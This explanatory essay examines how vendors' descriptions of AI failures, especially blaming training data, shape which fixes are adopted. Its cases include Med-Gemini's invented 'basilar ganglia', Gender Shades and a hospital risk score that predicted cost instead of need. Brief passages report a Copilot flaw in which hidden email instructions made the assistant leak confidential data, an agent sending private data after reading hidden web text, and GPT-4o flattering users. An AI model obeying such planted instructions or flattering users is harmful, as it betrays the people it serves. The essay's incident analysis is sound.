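# How vendor framing of AI failures shapes what counts as a fix

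## How describing a failure points to a remedy

Before anyone can fix a serious mistake by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone has to say what went wrong. The vendor, which develops or sells the system, may say that the model learned from poor data or that an engineer introduced a bug. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, may complain that nobody tested it on local patients. A regulator may ask whether staff used it for a purpose the maker never intended. Each description points to a different repair with a different cost, and in medicine the choice also determines whether the next patient faces the same risk.

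A *fix* here is a change that the parties accept as settling a failure, whether or not it prevents a repeat. The definition is broad because companies, hospitals and regulators can close a case without knowing whether the change worked. The claim at issue is that vendors' descriptions of failures steer money and rules towards better data and away from testing systems, monitoring them in use and limiting where people may use them.

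### Frames and causal stories

Social scientists call this kind of influence *framing*, which means describing an event so that some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. In *Framing* (1993), a widely used account, the communication scholar Robert Entman reduced it to selection and salience. A speaker selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The speaker can use a frame to do up to four things: define the problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists covering the Cold War picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned their aggression as atheistic and commended US support for the other side.

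A single sentence can define a problem, identify its cause, judge those responsible and suggest a remedy. "The model had seen too few scans of older women" defines the problem as a gap in what the model learned and places the cause in the data. It also treats the makers' mistake as an oversight, which deserves only mild blame, and implies that the remedy is more scans. Google framed a failure the same way when it said that its medical model Med-Gemini had picked up the name of a non-existent brain structure from mistranscribed training text.

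Entman illustrates how strong such effects can be with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of subjects, but by only 22% when the psychologists described the same programmes by the number who would die. Both descriptions were accurate and identical in content, whereas a vendor's account of an error usually differs from a clinician's in content too. The experiment therefore illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to its size in disputes over AI. Entman also warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, so a press statement that blames the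 data is not, by itself, evidence that anyone reallocated money.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people accept many bad conditions as fate until someone tells them a *causal story*, an account of how the harm came about and who caused it. They then begin to demand government action. In a later book, Stone described conflicts over these stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, 2015). Whoever wins the fight determines who takes the blame and who has standing as a "fixer". If the problem is in the training data, the natural fixers are the people who hold that data, and they usually work for the vendor.

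The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four types of causal story as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose could fit any of them. In the accidental story, any statistical system errs now and then. In the inadvertent story, the developers did not realise that their dosing tables were out of date. In the mechanical story, the system did what it was built to do, which was to produce fluent answers. In the intentional story, the company knew about the problem and released the system anyway. Someone who believes the accidental story will probably ask for nothing, while someone who believes the intentional one will want a penalty. People explained the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii both as one person's error, which invites discipline or retraining, and as a flaw in the warning system, which invites a redesign.

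A story about what caused a problem does not always lead to the policy one would expect. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces how two newspapers explained measles after the vaccine arrived, first as an accident of nature, then as the result of ignorance or careless budget cuts, and finally as the work of people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone associated stories of intent with conservatives, yet as the coverage moved that way, vaccination policy moved in a liberal direction, with a larger federal role. According to *The influence of policy narratives on evidence-informed decision-making in health policy*, an analysis of Swedish health policies, a problem can also emerge in response to a solution already proposed. A company with a large data-labelling operation may come to see its failures as labelling problems because it already has a way to fix those, with no intent to deceive.

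### From the event to a closed case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. One night the program misses a collapsed lung on an image from a portable bedside machine, the doctor on duty trusts the result, and the patient deteriorates.

1. **An output goes wrong.** The program marks the image as clear.
2. **Someone describes it.** The doctor reports a missed collapsed lung. The vendor's support desk records a poor-quality portable image.
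3. **Readers of the description infer a cause.** The doctor's words direct attention to the program, the support desk's to the picture and to the pictures the model learned from.
4. **The cause falls to an owner.** The vendor controls the code and the training data; the hospital controls its scanners, staffing and training.
5. **The owner chooses a remedy,** most easily from the things it already knows how to do.
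6. **Someone declares the matter closed.** The vendor publishes a release note, or the hospital's safety committee signs off the report.

An investigator can return to an earlier step, but each step narrows the options for the next, so the first description may influence the remedy more than its author intended.

Finding an owner is harder than the list suggests. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) applies Stone's theory to American state policy on AI and proposes an "agent test" to establish, before anyone writes a remedy, whom a causal story identifies: a responsible institution, an intentional perpetrator, a regulated company or an affected person. Across seven kinds of harm in North Carolina's record, enforcement provisions applied to offenders, creators and developers, while public agencies that deployed AI were subject only to recommendations. Gaikwad and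 colleagues also observe that diffuse harms rarely produce the named agents on which Stone's account depends. A program causes such a harm if it misses slightly more collapsed lungs than it should across fifty hospitals, because no single patient's case shows the problem and no single party need feel responsible for it.

The party responsible for an AI failure may do nothing about it, even when that party is known. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports on AI failures, and found that identifiable responsible parties did not necessarily bring more accountability. The database had a tagged public response for only 48 of 962 incidents.

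### Who can see the cause

At several points in this chain, the vendor holds information that others lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs. The paper covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, but much of the list also applies to an X-ray program. Describing the error properly requires activity logs, which record what the system received and returned. To infer the cause, the investigator also needs documentation of the training data and methods, and change logs showing what the developer altered between versions. Checking the remedy may require access to the same version of the system, with the same settings, to re-run the failure. Developers and deployers hold most of this information, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

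The hospital also has its own knowledge of the failure, such as which machine took the image, how busy the ward was, and what happened to the patient. The vendor may never learn the patient's outcome. But the hospital's knowledge is mostly about the event and its consequences, while the vendor's is mostly about the technical cause.

A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how a vendor's description of a failure can leave the public relying on the vendor's word that it is fixed. Researchers found that an attacker could make the assistant disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. Public advisories described what had happened but omitted the details that would explain how and why the assistant complied. There are good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but as Ezell and colleagues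 point out, outside investigators would need logs, reasoning traces and the patch's change log to judge whether the repair was adequate.

Outsiders usually have to infer why an AI system failed. Transport accidents sometimes get a public investigation with a published technical report, but most entries in the AI Incident Database rest on news stories, and Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that these lack the technical detail developers would need to learn from them. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) wrote that causes are "seldom known by outsiders" and tried to fill the gap with expert judgement. Their annotators tagged 41 incidents with the system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of its failure, and marked each tag as "known" or "potential". About 51% were potential. That figure understates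 the guesswork about methods and causes, because it includes the goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal tag was certain, around 61% of the tags for methods and causes were educated guesses.

A vendor that gives no definite cause for a failure may be uncertain rather than secretive. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company said several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues cite this as a case where the cause was not obvious even to the developer. The vendor still has an advantage over outsiders because it can investigate the cause and decides who else can.

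### Four families of remedy

Most of the remedies that people propose for AI errors belong to four families.

- *Data curation* means collecting, selecting, cleaning, relabelling or removing the data a model learns from. The vendor in the X-ray case might add ten thousand portable images and retrain.
- *Evaluation* means testing a system against stated criteria, before release or at the site where people will use it.
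- *Monitoring* means tracking its performance and harms while it is in use.
- A *deployment limit* restricts where, when, by whom or for what anyone may use the system. Withdrawal is the extreme case.

Ordinary software repair, such as a patch or a return to the previous version, is not one of the four, but as with data curation, the vendor changes the product and the hospital carries on as before. The table pairs common explanations with the remedy each tends to suggest. The last column is inferred from who controls the remedy, and contracts, insurance or a court can change who pays.

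| Explanation of the error | Usual remedy | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unrepresentative data | Data curation and retraining | Vendor; also hospitals that supply or label records |
| A bug or one faulty change | Patch or return to an earlier version | Vendor |
| Misuse | Warnings, staff training, stricter instructions | Deployer and its staff |
| Too little testing | Evaluation | Vendor before release; deployer on site |
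| Cases in use have drifted away from the training data (*dataset shift*) | Monitoring, then retraining | Deployer, or both under contract |
| The task does not suit the system | Deployment limit | Vendor in lost sales; deployer in lost savings |

A vendor that wanted only to save money would not always blame the data, since the table shows that the vendor bears most of the cost of fixing it. Blaming misuse would cost the vendor less. (Device engineers prefer the term *use error*, which assigns no blame.) But blaming the data points to a remedy that lets the vendor keep selling the product and do the work itself.

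### What each remedy changes

A simple formula, devised for this reference and not taken from the literature, helps to compare remedies:

**expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity**

Suppose the program reads 100,000 images a year and gets 2% wrong, or 2,000 images. If doctors miss one in ten of these errors, 200 errors reach patients. If each counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 200 units a year.

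Data curation and software repair affect the error rate. A deployment limit affects the number of uses, and also the severity of errors if it confines the system to low-stakes work. Monitoring can reduce the share of errors that go uncaught if the warning comes while a doctor can still act on it. It can also reduce the number of images a faulty version reads before someone switches it off. A monthly audit that finds errors after patients have gone home has neither effect until someone responds to it.

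Evaluation changes none of the four factors by itself, so its value depends on what people do with the results. Suppose a test groups the images by the type of machine that took them and finds an error rate of 6% for the 20,000 portable images and 1% for the other 80,000. The average is still 2%, but portable images now account for 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. Better training data that halved the portable error rate would reduce expected harm from 200 units to 140. A second reader who halved the share of uncaught errors across all images would reduce it to 100. Barring the program from portable images would reduce it to 80, but would also eliminate a fifth of the program's uses. Other numbers would give a different ranking, but without the test the hospital would not know that the last option was worth considering.

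The formula has two weaknesses. It includes only harm that passes through the system, so when the hospital bars the program from portable images, it leaves out whatever doctors then miss on their own. The factors are also not independent. If retraining cut the overall error rate to 1%, but doctors came to trust the program so much that they missed two errors in ten instead of one, expected harm would be 200 units again.

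### Several true causes at once

Often several of these explanations are right at once. In the X-ray case, the training set may have held few portable images, the hospital may have skipped a local test, and the instructions may have advised against bedside use on a page nobody read. Correcting any one of these problems might have kept the patient safe. Pittaras and McGregor found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, before counting any organisational ones. The first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, public investigators published unusually full reports. Richards and colleagues describe a later study that used these reports and other material to identify twenty-four separate sources of risk, some technical and some organisational or cultural.

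A failure with several causes usually has several possible remedies, available to different parties. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious text and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could filter inputs better, or someone else could block the agent from such sites. Broad labels hide these choices. The label "distribution shift" could cover two crashes of the same self-driving car, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Annotators using public information attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", meaning a problem with the data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that someone with the developer's records could ask whether the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were at fault.

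A vendor can therefore mislead without saying anything false. The statement "The training data contained too few portable images" may be accurate and still leave a hospital unaware that a local test would have exposed the weakness and that limiting bedside use would protect patients during retraining. Naming only one cause is not wrong in itself, since nobody can list them all. Leaving out a cause does harm when it would have led the hospital or the regulator to a different remedy, and a reader who has only the vendor's account will have difficulty noticing the omission.

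## Blaming the training data

Google's account of the Med-Gemini error is a *data explanation*, which attributes an error to missing, wrong or unrepresentative data. The company first changed the incorrect word without comment, then called it a typo, and blamed the data only after a neurologist complained in public. Google would have had to do something different under each of these descriptions, and under the ones that clinicians offered.

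### A brain structure that does not exist

Med-Gemini is a family of models that Google made by training its general-purpose Gemini model further on medical data. In May 2024, Google's researchers presented three of them in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, which includes a report that one model wrote from a CT scan of a patient's head. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help to control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, but there are no "basilar ganglia". The researchers labelled the report a correct example and used it to show that the model could find things a radiologist had missed. Oddly, the report's next sentence is that no infarction is seen. This presumably refers to a new infarct, but a doctor would have had to guess.

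The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the error. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also does AI research, spotted it and alerted the authors and the company. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post that announced the model, without noting the change, and did not correct the paper. Its employees told Moore that "basilar" was a typo.

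Moore then publicly criticised the silent edit, and Google restored the original output with a caption. The caption, in Corrado and Barral's post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (2024), describes "basilar" as a "common mis-transcription of 'basal'" that the model had learned from its training data, and adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The caption was still there in July 2026. The paper still contained the error when The Verge asked about the case in August 2025, and a Google spokesman said the system had found a real abnormality but used an incorrect term for it.

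Clinicians took it more seriously. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at Providence, an American healthcare system, called this kind of error "super dangerous" and said, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors typically treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a *hallucination*, a fluent invention by the model, than a typo. Jonathan Chen, a professor at Stanford's medical school, was willing to leave open which of the two it was.

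### What each description would require

The model generated the word, so the quiet edit replaced its real output with something it had not written, in a figure meant to show what it could write. Correcting the page would have been a complete repair if someone at Google had mistyped the word.

If the training data caused the error, the fix would take more work. Google would have to search its training reports for "basilar ganglia", correct them, retrain the model and check that it no longer produced the phrase. The explanation is plausible because the model learned largely from free-text reports, and the people who write those make mistakes. Anyone with access to the reports could also test it by counting how often the phrase occurs. The caption gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase was rare or common in the training data.

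If the word was a hallucination, correcting one phrase in the training data would not remove the model's tendency to invent things. Google's results suggest that this tendency was real. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, a radiologist compared the model's reports with the originals for 92 head and neck scans. About 53% of the model's reports would have led to the right care, and 17% were at least as good as the original. The radiologist also noted the model's errors in cases where only the original would have led to the right care. Roughly half were missed findings, and the other half were inventions, such as cysts or bleeding around the brain that the patient did not have. The figures are rough, because only one radiologist graded the reports and the model saw only one series of images from each scan, but a misspelling in the training text would not explain why the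 model reported bleeding that wasn't there.

The remedy for hallucination is to measure how often the model invents findings and warn the reader when it may have. Shah wanted one model to check another's output in real time, and said Providence already had "confabulation alerts" where it used AI. In *Google Healthcare AI Model Med‑Gemini Allegedly Produces Non‑Existent 'Basilar Ganglia' Term*, an automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database labeled the case "lack of capability or robustness", which is closer to the clinicians' view than to Google's.

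Shah worried mainly that human reviewers would not catch such errors, and Chen pointed to *automation bias*, the habit of checking less carefully when a system is usually right. On this view, it matters little where the model got the word, and the useful fixes are to test doctors and the model together, require a second human opinion, or keep the model away from decisions where an error could do serious harm. More than 50 authors and their reviewers missed the error, which is some evidence for this view. Google did not directly answer The Verge's question about why they missed it.

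The second half of the caption may have narrowed the fix more than the first. If the meaning of the report is unchanged, there is no clinical error to investigate, whatever caused the wording. Most neurologists would probably read "basilar ganglia" as "basal ganglia", so the statement is defensible for them. It is harder to defend for a hurried doctor in another specialty or a second program that acts on the report. Shah had seen something similar at Providence, where a clinician mistakenly recorded a cancer test as negative and an AI tool kept repeating the mistake from the notes.

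Google attributed this error to the training data, but Corrado and Barral wrote that Med-Gemini was not on sale and needed considerable further research before real-world use. The paper also advises users more generally to evaluate such models on their own patients. Nobody has reported that the error harmed a patient.

### Gender Shades and the case for more diverse data

In face recognition, the data explanation had much better support and led to a large, measurable repair. The repair followed an outside test, *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru examined three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. This task is simpler than identifying someone, but the companies sold both in the same sets of face-analysis tools.

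Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

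Overall, the programs were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, but their accuracy varied by group. The last two columns of the table give the gap between each program's best and worst group, first in 2017 and then in a repeat of the test in August 2018.

| Program | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
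|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 21 | 2 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34 | 4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34 | 17 |

MIT News reported that two of the programs were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not see what the programs had learned from, because none of the companies described its training data. They tested one rival explanation, that the African parliaments had published worse photographs. South Africa's portraits were sharp and consistent and showed people of many skin tones, so they looked at those alone. The pattern held, and Microsoft's program made errors only on darker-skinned women in this group. They concluded that image quality could not fully explain the results. They wrote that darker skin might not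 be the whole cause either, since it might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They also criticised the companies for fixing the score at which a face counted as male or female and giving customers no way to change it.

Microsoft responded in June 2018 with an explanation that was almost entirely about data. It wrote that AI technologies "are only as good as the data used to train them", and IBM made nearly the same remark about its own program. Microsoft reported that it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. It had expanded and revised its training data and the test data used for evaluation, begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. In the same article, Microsoft researcher Hanna Wallach cautioned that collecting data would not solve everything,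 because a system trained to imitate the decisions of a biased society will reproduce that society's biases.

The repeat test supported much of the companies' case. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the programs and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on that group, with error rates of 31.37% and 22.50%. This suggests that publicly naming the three companies had pushed them to act, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017.

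The companies changed other things too and published few details, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better data. The size of the improvement was also open to dispute. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. The outside auditors found 16.97%. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will get results closer to the auditors'. Even when the data explanation was largely right, it took an independent evaluation to find the fault and another to show how much of it remained. A program that guesses gender well may still be poor at recognising individuals.

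### Where the new faces came from

Fixing a training set that lacks darker faces requires collecting more of them. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with notes describing each person's appearance. IBM promoted it as a way to reduce bias, but had not obtained express consent from the photographers or the people pictured. Price (2019) reported this in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*, following an investigation by NBC News.

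IBM's defence followed from its description of the problem. The company said the project was research to make face recognition more accurate, not a commercial product, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). The photographers had also published their pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. But many had never imagined this kind of reuse, and a photographer's licence does not establish that the person in the picture consented. Greg Peverill-Conti, who had taken more than 700 of the photographs, said none of his subjects knew their pictures were being used this way, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*, which also reports IBM's assurance that people could opt out. The NBC reporter Olivia Solon, quoted by Santa Clara University, found it "almost impossible" to get pictures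 removed because IBM required photographers to email links to them. One photographer later led a class action against the company, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the research site Exposing.ai.

Google's attempt to collect faces in person went no better. Contractors employed by the staffing firm Randstad offered people on the street $5 gift cards for scans to improve face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone. In October 2019, some of them told reporters that managers had directed them towards people with darker skin, including homeless people, who were "the least likely to say anything to the media". They described passing the scan off as a "selfie game" and hurrying people past the consent form, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly used questionable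 methods to improve facial recognition* (2019) attributed the focus on darker skin to an interest in diversity.

The diagnosis may still have been right, and a company could recruit informed volunteers and pay them properly. Data curation usually looks like an expense for the vendor, but here some of the burden fell on people who had neither bought the product nor complained about it. Describing the problem as "too few darker faces" defined it as a shortage, which a company in a hurry would naturally try to fix by gathering more data.

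### The police moratoria

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Black man, three large companies limited sales of face recognition. IBM said it would stop selling it for the foreseeable future, and its chief executive wrote to Congress calling for police reform. Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition system for a year to give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until there was a federal law governing it.

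Accuracy was part of the case against these sales. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mug shots and got 28 false matches, though Amazon disputed the test and its confidence threshold. But a company that thought accuracy was the only problem could have kept selling while it gathered more faces. The moratoria responded to a different concern, about what police might do with the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still has that concern. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues for the group that police use is too dangerous whether or not the technology is fully accurate. On that view, better data could even make matters worse, because police would have more reason to use a system that rarely made mistakes.

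In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). In 2024, the company said the pause was still in force. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that a former employee, Charles Forrest, disputed this in a British lawsuit, alleging that Amazon had sold Rekognition services to police in the UK.

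The pause does not cover armies. According to a second-hand summary, Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, leaked documents show that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. The documents do not establish that the tool determined any arrest. Amazon's cloud division said it could not see what its customers do. If that is true, Amazon would also find it hard to enforce a limit on police use.

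The federal rules that Amazon hoped for in 2020 have been slow to arrive. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 members of Congress revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender classifier, four years after repairing it, rather than only limiting who could use it. It cited the risk that customers would use such tools to stereotype people or discriminate against them.

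### A dispute over copied articles

Vendors also blame training data in copyright disputes. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and gave examples of a model reproducing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024, in a post called *OpenAI and journalism*, that such copying was a "rare bug" it was working to eliminate. The company said the bug was more common when the same text appeared many times in the training data, which implies that the fix is to remove the duplicates. OpenAI also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts to get the results, so it blamed a software fault, a data fault and misuse in the same post.

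The Times also blamed the training data, but its complaint was that OpenAI had used its articles without permission. Removing duplicates would not resolve that complaint, since it applies even to a single unlicensed copy. Both sides could agree that the training data was the cause and still disagree widely about the fix. The newspaper asked for damages and for the destruction of models and training sets that contained its work.

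### Why the explanation appeals, and when it is right

A data fault is convenient for a vendor because its own engineers can repair it while the product stays on sale. The repair also has a visible end, since a company can count the images it has added, retrain the model and announce a lower error rate, as Microsoft did, whereas monitoring a product costs money for as long as anyone uses it. These are inferences from the companies' incentives. Nothing in the public statements of Google, Microsoft or IBM shows that anyone blamed the data for these reasons.

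Vendors often blame the data because the data are at fault. The face programs failed worst on the people whom common face datasets left out. After the companies revised their products, in large part by improving the data, the errors fell sharply. A hospital whose patients were missing from the training set would have good reason to demand the same fix. Treating data explanations as excuses by default would delay repairs that work.

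Interviews with people who build AI systems also cast doubt on the claim that companies prefer to spend on data. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania, Highfill and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 people who built such systems for high-stakes fields, including health, in India, the United States and parts of East and West Africa. The interviewers, who worked at Google, asked about *data cascades*, which are problems that start in the data and grow into larger failures later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one. They described data work as poorly rewarded compared with building models, which brought publications and promotion.

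This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that vendors spend heavily on data because they like to talk about it. It does not settle the matter, because the 53 practitioners were not a random sample and they compared data work with model-building, while the claim compares it with evaluation, monitoring and limits on use. A company could neglect all four. It could also neglect its data for years and then blame the data when something went wrong, since blaming the data takes much less effort than improving it. Many of the cascades were discovered only after deployment, often when a model trained on clean data was used in messier conditions. Better data might have prevented those failures, but testing under real conditions could have revealed them sooner.

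## What better data can and cannot repair

Whether better data would have prevented a failure depends on what was wrong with the data. People use "poor data quality" for at least four faults: wrong records, groups missing from the data, a badly chosen target, and dataset shift after release. A vendor can promise better data in response to any of them, but collecting and cleaning records repairs some much better than others.

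### Four faults under one name

*Wrong records* misstate the facts, like a scan filed under the wrong diagnosis or a report that misspells "basal ganglia". Data curation works best on this kind of fault. The main obstacle is that a large language model learns from more text than anyone can read.

*Missing groups* are kinds of patient, machine or situation that the training set barely contains. Collecting more examples can repair this, as the repeat test of the face programs suggested, if the vendor has correctly identified who or what is missing. Developers often define groups by race, sex and age, an assumption that *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, calls flawed. A training set can include patients of every race and still consist of images that closely resemble one another. A patient whose image looks different,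 perhaps because of the scanner or the technician, is then at greater risk of an error.

Paragon proposes software that would compare each patient's image with the device's training and test images before the device reads it. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could decline to use the device. This would limit deployment for individual patients without requiring new data. Paragon favours this approach partly because it would not force vendors to disclose their training data.

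A model with a *badly chosen target* learns to predict something other than what its users need to know, even if the records are accurate and include every group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of death. Fewer of these patients did die, because hospitals had treated them aggressively. But doctors deciding who needs a bed want to know how patients would fare if everyone got the same care. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same misleading pattern.

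*Dataset shift* can degrade a model even if its data were good at release. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients. Retraining on recent local records can help, and some hospitals have done this with the sepsis model sold by the records company Epic. But someone has to notice the shift first, so this kind of curation depends on monitoring.

### A program that predicted cost instead of need

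The best-documented case of a badly chosen prediction target comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and they use commercial software to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders almost never see together.

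The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cause was that the software predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, while the hospital wanted to know who would need care. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. Those with the median score went on to cost $5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers such as transport, time off work and distrust of doctors, and to how doctors treated Black patients.

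To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which is not available to any software in advance, so the figure does not show what a new target would achieve in practice.

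For that, they trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
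| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might reasonably hesitate to make that change. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a defensible target and standard across the industry.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. A larger sample brings a model's estimate of next year's cost closer to the true cost, but the gap between cost and need exists in American healthcare itself and would remain even if the model had the records of every patient in the country. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

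The manufacturer's own analysis supports this. When the researchers got in touch, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital sample, and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, the new target was still an experiment that they hoped to build into a later version of the product.

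Adding more *kinds* of data can make things worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size they tried, and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is a good predictor of future spending, so including it made the larger model's scores follow cost more closely and illness less closely.

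Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved a general condition under which leaving out an input improves predictions of what matters. For models of a simple linear form, this happens when, with the other inputs held fixed, the extra input tends to rise with the stand-in (here, cost) but fall with what matters (need), or the reverse. If the stand-in differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps. Developers rarely have a measure of the truth to check which situation they are in.

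Choosing a new target is a data remedy under the broad definition of curation, because it relabels the examples that the model learns from. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels. In practice, though, changing the target is a different job from gathering and cleaning records, because someone has to decide what the product is for. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the University of Chicago's business school, advises developers to settle that before they work on the data. A vendor that heard only "biased data" might well buy more insurance claims and keep the same target.

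Some evaluations would also have missed the problem. The software would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about standard checks of validity. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses. Human review made little difference. Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores.

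### Errors that perfect data would still produce

Language models are harder to fix with better data, because they can produce false statements even after learning only from true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove this. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper treats the two stages of training separately. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to be more useful and truthful.

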